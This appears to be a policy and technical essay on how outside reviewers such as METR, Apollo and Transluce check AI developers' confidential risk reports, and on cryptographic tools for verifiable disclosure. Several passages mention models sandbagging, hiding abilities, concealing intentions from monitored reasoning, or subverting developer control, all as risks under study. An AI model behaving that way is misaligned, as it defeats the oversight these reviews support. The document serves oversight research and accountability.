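A developer that can't publish its model's 15 harmful chemistry replies can still show them to a chemist who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the developer writes that three replies contain workable instructions, the chemist can read all 15 and say publicly whether that count is right. Readers still can't check the count themselves, but they can rely on the chemist instead of only the developer. However, the chemist's contract usually lets the developer remove things from what the chemist writes.

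METR has published several reviews of this kind. Most concern Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders have few other ways to check these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals partly with unreleased models, which the public can't test.

### From confidential draft to published review

A typical review has five steps.

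1. The developer gives the reviewer the full version of its report and marks what it plans to cut.
2. The reviewer asks questions, and the developer answers with documents, written replies or interviews.
3. The reviewer writes a judgement.
4. The developer reads the judgement and removes anything it considers confidential.
5. The reviewer publishes what is left, with a redaction statement.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed roughly this process. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent a small METR team the draft report, the proposed cuts and the replacement text. METR also read a critical review by Anthropic staff and sample data from earlier tests. It then asked for more detail on five points, including whether any employee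 had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no whistleblower complaints about sabotage risks.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge how extensive the cuts were, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how its models differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that all of this was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which only someone with both versions can do.

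One group of cuts affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR recommended publishing a summary of this evidence. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR some details about Opus 4.1 and an estimate of the increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) used to train Opus 4. METR thought the company was right to withhold the rest. Readers now knew exactly where they were relying on METR's judgement, and that METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates, which made its agreement weaker evidence on this point than on others.

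Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the report, but they also meant that readers saw less of what Anthropic would have published without a reviewer.

A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. Both sides understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. But an informal understanding is weak protection for a reviewer with unfavorable findings, and later contracts have been more explicit.

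### Asking the developer to vouch for the facts

A reviewer can't search a developer's files for everything that might undermine its case. METR therefore gives developers an *assurance checklist* of facts that METR's conclusion depends on. The developer states whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. METR used such a list in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic completed a similar one for the October review.

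The list asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability, that it had never seen the model underperform on purpose during training, and that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance. It also asked Anthropic to confirm that METR had seen everything else Anthropic knew of that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

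The catch-all is probably the most useful item, because it turns an omission into a false statement. Suppose the developer that published only the best of its 27 scores also hides the other 26 from its reviewer, but confirms in writing that it has disclosed every relevant result. Any employee who knows about the other scores can then prove that the developer lied.

Even honest answers can be wrong, and the checklist alone would not have corrected one such mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

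METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had done one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, because even if one in ten of the relevant employees would know that an answer was false and say so, interviewing one at random would have only a 10% chance of exposing it. Interviewing 15 would raise that to 79%.

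METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so readers don't know which statements Anthropic confirmed. A yes or no beside each statement would usually reveal little. An explanation of a "no" might reveal a training method, but the developer could redact the explanation and leave the "no".

### A report with no marked redactions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted copy and other internal material, and its review discusses the cuts Anthropic made for the public version. This time METR published separate reviews of the report it had received in February and the version Anthropic sent on 3 March, and told readers to rely on the first. Readers could see what METR had objected to before Anthropic made changes.

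METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which it could have known without special access.

METR's next review, in May, shows why the number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Yet the report relied substantially on evidence that the company published only in summary: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of the underlying material through other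 work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

Summaries can contain mistakes that readers can't see. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, and a single answer can matter in a small survey.

METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It agreed in the end because of evidence that came out later, including its own tests of the model. A headline such as "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the review's main criticism.

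A redaction statement should therefore cover evidence that never appeared in the report as well as text the developer removed from it. It could list each piece of evidence the conclusion relies on and mark it as published, summarised or withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a shorter statement that comes close to this. METR wrote that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

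### November 2026, when most of the key evidence stayed secret

Two METR publications in autumn 2026 show that a contract's wording is a poor guide to how a developer will use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't alter any conclusions. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the August report.

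METR had much deeper access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Brinsa adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

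The public saw much less of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

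Readers can examine some conclusions better than others.

| METR's conclusion | What supports it in public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before | Benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as they used to (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 | Other ways of analysing the same scores, which give 1.1 to 2.9 |
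| AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Mostly METR's judgement, drawing partly on hidden evidence |

A reader who ignored the confidential evidence could still reach the first conclusion, since the public trend alone points to a figure near two. It would be less certain, because including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The third conclusion is much harder to check. METR called it substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anyone who bases a policy on the 80% is relying heavily on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on it more than would be ideal.

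METR disclosed other limits too. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### The August wording and METR's verdict

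Anthropic left its doubt about whether AI had already doubled the speed of its research out of the public version of its August report, but the same access let METR see it. Journalists could report only the public wording. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported in August that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

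In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The doubt that Anthropic left out in August was therefore substantive, since it concerned how close the company was to a threshold it had set for itself. Readers waited almost three months for the correction, which is a long delay for information about how fast AI is improving.

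### A parliamentary committee asks for the unredacted report

A redaction that is reasonable for the general public may be too broad for a regulator or a legislature. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested METR's full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave the same reason that METR had published and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. She called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

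Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument about Anthropic's stated reason, because a committee of MPs doesn't train AI models. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, but a supervised reading room would reduce that risk. MPs might need a technical adviser to read the report for them and interpret its measurements of algorithmic progress. Even then, a second reader who doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill would make METR's conclusions more credible.

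### What the autumn 2026 contracts allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both let reviewers work inside the company in autumn 2026, but on different terms. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and described rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

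Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of these agreements in unusual detail. The pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examines whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The table compares the pilot's terms with those of METR's study at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 6 weeks |
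| Access | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Requests for more | Anthropic could refuse | OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and the answers |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None, apart from computing, equipment and workspace |
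| Redactions | Any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Findings about unreleased models | Publishable, subject to redaction | Not publishable |
| Disclosing the effect of redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the biggest difference. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Under Transluce's terms, the public would learn nothing from the pilot about such a model, even if the results contained no trade secrets. A general summary, such as whether OpenAI's tests worked as well on the internal model as on released ones, would probably do little harm to OpenAI's business.

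The OpenAI agreement is also better because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. This means at least one body above the company's managers will see what they removed. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, so it can't fully replace an outside reader.

OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part. It has good reasons to screen them for security and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to exclude a persistent critic. Transluce could guard against this by publishing the number of people OpenAI rejected and the type of reason for each.

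### Apollo Research and OpenAI disagree about scope

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot does not offer this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's voluntary agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, soon complained publicly. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

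In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources.

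These statements could be compatible. OpenAI listed kinds of material, while Meinke complained about how much of the company's work the material covered. Apollo could receive models, records and monitoring data that all relate to one stage of training one model. If so, it could probably say something about its first question but very little about internal use. Publishing the part of the contract that defines the scope would largely settle the matter and probably wouldn't expose any secrets.

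The dispute shows the value of letting reviewers describe their working conditions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, Apollo might have spent four months on a narrow question and published a reassuring result that readers assumed covered all of OpenAI's models. Instead, readers know about the disagreement before any result exists.

### Lizzeri's certifier

The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with no competitors may make the most money by telling buyers almost nothing about the products it inspects.

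Suppose five developers each have one model to sell. If buyers knew how safe each model was, they would pay $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million for them. Buyers can't tell the models apart, but a certifier can. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and it sticks to both. Buyers assume that any model without a certificate is the worst one, worth $1 million.

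The certifier could give every customer the same certificate, which would show only that it had examined the model. If all five developers bought one, buyers would expect a certified model to be worth the average, $3 million. A certificate would then raise a model's price by $2 million, so each developer would pay a fee of up to that much. The certifier would earn nearly $10 million without telling buyers anything they didn't already know.

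The certifier would earn only about 60% as much from honest, detailed certificates. If it revealed each model's exact value, the developer with the worst model would pay nothing for a certificate, and the other four would pay up to $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million. The most it could earn from a single fee is nearly $6 million, for example by charging just under $2 million, which only the developers of the three best models would pay.

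Lizzeri also considered the case where some products are worse than useless to buyers. The certifier then rejects those products and passes all others, so buyers learn only that a product meets a minimum standard. Readers may learn similarly little from a finding that catastrophic risk is "very low" if the evidence behind it is secret.

The model depends on several assumptions, and reviews of AI developers break most of them.

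| Lizzeri's assumption | AI reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The certifier wants to maximise its fees | METR and Transluce took no payment for the work described above |
| The certifier chooses what to reveal | The developer can redact after seeing the findings |
| The certifier measures quality perfectly | METR's estimate of acceleration could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 instead of 2 |
| Buyers assume the worst without a certificate | Many customers buy AI systems that no outside reviewer has examined |
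| There is only one certifier | There are several, but they usually study different questions |

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but competition would help less here because the greater obstacle is the developer's control over publication. If OpenAI's four assessors all accept similar redaction clauses, hiring a fifth won't make more evidence public.

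Unpaid reviewers can still have a reason to be lenient, because they need access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Leniency can make a review much less informative. Suppose 20% of developers' reports overstate how safe their models are, and a reviewer objects to 80% of those and to 5% of the sound ones. If the reviewer doesn't object to a report, the chance that it overstates safety falls from 20% to 5%. If fear of losing access means the reviewer objects to only 40% of the overstated reports, the chance falls only to about 14%.

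METR's record so far doesn't suggest it is very lenient. In May it called Anthropic's published evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. But it has mostly agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions, and outsiders can't tell how often a stricter reviewer with the same evidence would have disagreed. A useful test would be to give two reviewers the same confidential file without letting either see the other's work.

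### Whether developers act on what reviewers find

A careful review does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond. Stephen Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports on advanced AI models, published from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

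Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, Casper and his co-authors found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

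The true rate of response is probably higher than 14%, because the requirement for explicit attribution excludes some fixes. A company might fix a flaw quietly, either to avoid alerting attackers or to avoid embarrassment, or it might have been working on the fix before the evaluator reported anything. Public documents don't show how much higher the true rate is.

Confidential reviews may produce a kind of response that the study would miss. After METR's questions in 2025, Anthropic corrected its statement about training pressure and revised its report before publishing it. It also suggested steps towards putting less of that pressure on future models, as METR had recommended. Correcting a report doesn't in itself make a model safer, but the suggested steps might, if Anthropic takes them.

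Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Reviewers could begin following up without waiting for a law. METR already numbers its disagreements and grades them by severity, so it could return after six months and publish how many the developer had fixed, disputed or left alone. For the chemistry model, the developer could state that it had blocked the three workable replies, and the reviewer could check by repeating the same requests and trying some new ones.

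## Fixing a report in advance and revealing only parts of it

A regulator that asks for the full version of a report two years after publication needs to know that nobody has changed it since. The developer can prove this with little computation if, when the report comes out, it publishes a short cryptographic value that commits it to the entire text. It can keep the text secret, reveal single passages later and prove that they belong to the original.

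### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

The hash must be long enough to keep a developer from finding two reports that share it. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025) warn in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* that versions of SHA-256 cut to 64 bits are unfit for security. A dishonest developer could find two reports with the same 64-bit hash after about five billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make within an hour, then publish the hash and decide later which report to produce. With the full 256 bits, the developer would need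 about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is infeasible.

Publishing a hash is a simple way to make a commitment. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes a commitment as binding if nobody can change the content afterwards, and hiding if the content stays secret. A plain SHA-256 hash is binding, but it hides only content that readers can't guess.

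A digital signature shows who made the commitment. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. Signing tools usually hash a file and sign the hash, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for Sigstore, a system for signing software. The signature on a 500-page report is therefore as short as the signature on one sentence.

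### A report in eight fields

Suppose the developer of the chemistry model divides its report into eight fields.

| | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model version | C-7 |
| 2 | Safeguards switched on | Safety training, output filter |
| 3 | Attempts per request | 1 |
| 4 | Effort spent on elicitation | 40 to 400 person-hours |
| 5 | Number of requests | 1,000 |
| 6 | Scoring rule | Share of requests refused |
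| 7 | Requests refused | 985 |
| 8 | Experts' verdict on the other 15 replies | Fail |

For each field the developer generates a random number called a salt, and hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together. This gives eight hashes, h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>8</sub>. The developer then hashes them in pairs until only one is left:

h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), and likewise h<sub>34</sub>, h<sub>56</sub> and h<sub>78</sub>

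h<sub>1234</sub> = H(h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>) and h<sub>5678</sub> = H(h<sub>56</sub>, h<sub>78</sub>)

root = H(h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>5678</sub>)

This structure is a Merkle tree. The developer signs the root and publishes it. Changing any of the eight values would change the root.

Suppose an insurer wants to know the number of attempts per request. The developer sends the value of field 3, its salt and the hashes h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>5678</sub>. The insurer then does four calculations.

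1. It hashes the salt, name and value to get h<sub>3</sub>.
2. It combines h<sub>3</sub> with h<sub>4</sub> to get h<sub>34</sub>.
3. It combines h<sub>12</sub> with h<sub>34</sub> to get h<sub>1234</sub>.
4. It combines h<sub>1234</sub> with h<sub>5678</sub> to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, the developer's report did give one attempt per request. The three hashes take up 96 bytes, and the insurer learns nothing from them about the other seven values. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the report, to ten for 1,024 fields and 20 for about a million. *Composable Attestation* (2026) uses the same method to check the parts of distributed AI systems.

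The salts stop readers from working out hidden fields by guessing. Suppose the developer left out the salts and revealed only field 7, the 985 refusals. It would have to send three hashes, including h<sub>8</sub>, which covers the experts' verdict. A reader could hash "pass" and "fail", compare both with h<sub>8</sub>, and learn that the experts had failed the model. With a random 128-bit salt, a reader making a trillion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possibility. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 bits and require a new salt for every field, so that revealing one salt doesn't expose the others.

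The developer should publish the field names even when it hides the values. Readers could then see that the developer is withholding an expert verdict and draw their own conclusions.

### Verifiable Credentials, SD-JWT and BBS

Developers could draw on three published designs instead of inventing their own format. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2025) is a web standard for recording who issued a statement, what it is about and what it claims. The standard's intended uses include digital wallets for health, travel and education, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. It describes how a statement is laid out, but what a reader can see depends on the kind of signature the issuer adds.

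Fett and colleagues' SD-JWT format uses salted hashes much like those above, but the issuer signs a plain list of them instead of a tree. The holder sends the whole list each time, along with the salts and values it wants to reveal. The list is a negligible 256 bytes for eight fields, but it grows to 32,000 bytes for 1,000 fields, where a Merkle tree would need about 320 bytes.

In BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, the issuer signs all the fields together and gets one signature of constant size, as the IETF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024) explains. For each reader, the holder generates a new zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature covering the fields it reveals, without ever showing the signature itself.

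| | What a reader of one field learns about the rest | Can two readers tell that they have the same report? |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | Roughly how many fields there are | Yes, from the root |
| W3C credential | Depends on the signature | Depends on the signature |
| SD-JWT | How many fields there are, unless the issuer adds decoy hashes | Yes, from the signature and hashes |
| BBS | How many fields there are | No, unless the revealed values give it away |

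An SD-JWT issuer can stop readers from linking disclosures by issuing a batch of copies with different salts, one for each reader. But the issuer can still recognise any copy that a reader passes back.

For most assurance reports, linking is harmless or even useful, because a buyer wants to know that the score and the number of attempts come from the same report. Linking would be a problem if developers reported near misses anonymously. With BBS, a developer could prove that an accredited evaluator had confirmed an incident without revealing whose incident it was, provided the evaluator had many clients. However, a large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, which is a drawback for documents that must remain trustworthy for many years. SD-JWT issuers can choose another signature algorithm.

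Another weakness of SD-JWT, which would affect press coverage of AI reports, is that anyone who receives a basic SD-JWT can remove some of the revealed fields and pass on the rest with the signature still valid. A reseller could receive "985 refused" and "verdict: fail" and forward only the first. Fett and colleagues offer an optional extra signature by the holder that fixes the set of revealed fields. They also forbid issuers to let holders hide anything readers need to judge whether a document is valid, such as the expiry date. An AI standard could apply the same rule to the number of attempts, since a refusal rate means little without it.

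Regulators would need to choose one of these formats, because they don't all work together. OpenWallet Foundation's *W3C Verifiable Credentials Data Model 2.0* warns that W3C credentials are not aligned with a separate credential format based on SD-JWT, and that software will reject a document that mixes the two.

### Registering a test before running it

A commitment can make it harder to drop an unfavourable result. Before testing, the developer could write a plan stating the model version, the number of requests, the scoring rule and the result that would change its mind. It would commit to the plan in a public register, run the test, then publish both the plan and the result.

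A developer who commits to test plans in advance could still register 27 of them and reveal only the one that went well. The register should therefore number its entries. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a ledger that does this for information that AI agents disclose. The ledger signs each record together with its number, and also signs the latest number, so a reader who has every record from 1 to the latest number knows that none is missing. In a numbered register of tests, a reader would likewise see that 26 plans had no results.

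The register should also set a deadline for results, so that readers can see when they are overdue. Developers would need a way to explain tests that failed for innocent reasons, such as a computer crash.

A developer could still test 27 variants privately and register only the luckiest. To prevent this, an outside evaluator should draw the requests after the developer has committed to a model. On new requests of the same kind, the lucky variant's score would probably fall from 985 to about 975, its long-run average.

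In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, the company doing the training also commits to its records before the checkers randomly choose which parts to examine. This order would also help a reviewer who regrades 50 of the 985 refusals. If the developer had already committed to all of its grades, it couldn't correct those 50 after learning which ones the reviewer had picked.

The plan itself can stay secret, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes for agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The agency hides its scoring rules so that applicants can't write to please the model, but records hashes of the model, the rules and the prompt. An auditor can then check that the agency used the rules it had approved. Bicakci stresses that this doesn't show the rules are fair. Holders of secret tests could use the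 same method to prove they hadn't changed a grading rule after seeing a model's answers.

### Checking the public version against the full one

California requires large developers to keep the unredacted text of their safety documents for five years, but the law doesn't require them to prove that the stored text is the original. After an accident, a developer could rewrite an embarrassing passage before handing the file over. If it had published a root for the full version at the start, any change to the text would be detectable.

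The developer could treat each passage as one field. For a report with 100 passages, the public version would contain the readable passages, each with up to seven hashes, and a numbered gap for each redaction. A regulator with doubts about a redacted passage could ask for only that passage's text and salt. This may suit a developer willing to show one passage but not the whole report.

Outside reviewers could do the same with their own reports. A parliamentary committee that later obtained an unredacted copy could then check that the developer had not cut anything from it.

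A developer that deleted the salts could claim that its files were genuine, and nobody could check. A redaction law that used commitments should therefore require developers to keep the salts as well as the text, and should treat the loss of a salt like the loss of a document.

### Conflicting versions and public logs

A dishonest developer could sign two reports, a "pass" for the regulator and a "fail" for an insurer it wanted to keep from suing, and both signatures would be valid. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording AI decisions, has the same problem with outside witnesses, who could sign conflicting histories and show them to different people.

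The usual remedy is a public log that anyone can read and whose operator can only add entries. Sigstore already keeps one for software signatures. A log of AI reports would reveal only each report's root, title and date. Readers would reject any report missing from the log, and anyone could see if the same report had two different roots.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing different logs to different people. To make this detectable, the operator arranges the log as a Merkle tree and regularly signs its root. Anyone can ask for a proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. For a log with a million entries, this proof takes about 20 hashes. Independent observers also compare the roots they receive. *AIREP* recommends checks of this kind because a single witness's signature can't rule out a second version of the log.

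### A signed statement can be false

A commitment proves that a statement hasn't changed, but it doesn't prove that the statement was true. If the chemistry developer's true count was 975, signing "985" would just preserve the error. *AIREP* says the same of its own records, since the holder of a valid key can sign a false report. The signature would still be useful as evidence, because the developer couldn't later deny what it had claimed.

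A signature is more useful to readers if it comes from someone other than the developer. For example, the experts who judged the 15 replies could sign field 8 themselves. Alternatively, software could calculate the figure and sign it before anyone can alter it.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to produce "verifiable property cards", which are model cards with signed entries. A program inside an enclave runs the test, then signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model and test data. Remote attestation shows which program ran the test and signed the statement. Producing the statement added at most 0.35% to the time needed to test a model for accuracy, but the six models were tiny by today's standards, with at most 15 million parameters.

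*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| What the signed statement covers | Extra time |
|---|---|
| An MMLU score, with the test data held in memory | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| An MMLU score, with the data read from disk one record at a time | 7.7% to 11.2% |
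| One reply from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds became 43.3 |
| A session of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds became 256 |

Hashing the model took most of the extra time for a single reply, so signing a whole session at once is much faster than signing each reply separately. The percentages for both systems exclude the overhead of using an enclave, but they still suggest that the extra time is a poor reason for publishing an unsigned benchmark score.

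Verified scores can still be hard to compare, because two developers might define the same field differently and both signatures would be valid. Duddu and colleagues' system partly solves this by listing which program may fill in which field. If two cards come from the same program and show the same hash for the test data, their scores mean the same thing. For fields that people fill in, each entry could name a numbered public definition, and STREAM's criteria would be a good starting point for these.

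### The substitution problem

Even a true and comparable report may describe a model that customers never use. This substitution problem can arise when a developer deliberately sends evaluators a more cautious model, switches to a cheaper one when demand is high, or updates the model after the test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for companies that pay a cloud provider to customise a model. These customers can't inspect the weights, so they can't tell whether they are getting the model they paid for.

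Publishing a hash of the assessed weights solves the problem for people who can obtain the weights. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a signing format for this. It lists the hash of every file in a model, including weights and settings, and puts one signature on the whole list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of software for signing and checking models of any size. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company now signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, so a customer can confirm that a downloaded model came from NVIDIA and that nobody has tampered with it.

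| Question | Does a published hash of the weights answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this downloaded model the one in the report? | Yes |
| Did two evaluators test the same model? | Yes, if each hashed the weights independently |
| Did the developer keep the assessed weights? | Yes, for a regulator that can examine them |
| Were the same filters and instructions in use? | Only if the hash covers those too |
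| Is a slightly altered copy equally safe? | No, because any change gives a different hash |
| Did this reply come from the assessed model? | No |

The question about altered copies matters because many people run quantized models, whose weights are rounded to save memory. Rounding changes the files, so the original signature no longer covers them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. The rounded model may behave almost identically to the original or less cautiously, and the hash can't show which.

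The problem in the last row of the table is the most serious one for closed models. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives only text, so the developer can print the correct hash beside every reply while a different model writes the replies. The hash is still worth publishing because it gives any later check something definite to compare against, but that check has to cover the computer that produces the replies.

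Jin and colleagues propose spot checks. While the model runs, the provider records the intermediate results that pass between blocks of the model's layers and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks blocks at random, and an enclave on the provider's side recalculates them from the committed weights and reports whether they match. The provider can't predict which blocks the customer will pick. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, fully rechecking 60 random replies would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it cheated on only one reply in 1,000, the chance would be about 6%.

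## Testing a hidden model with a hidden test inside a secure enclave

Jin and colleagues use an enclave only to recheck samples of a model's work. A developer and an evaluator can also run a whole test inside one. The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the questions, and neither sees what the other supplied. An evaluator could send the same 1,000 secret chemistry requests to every developer's model, and scores of 985 and 970 would be directly comparable.

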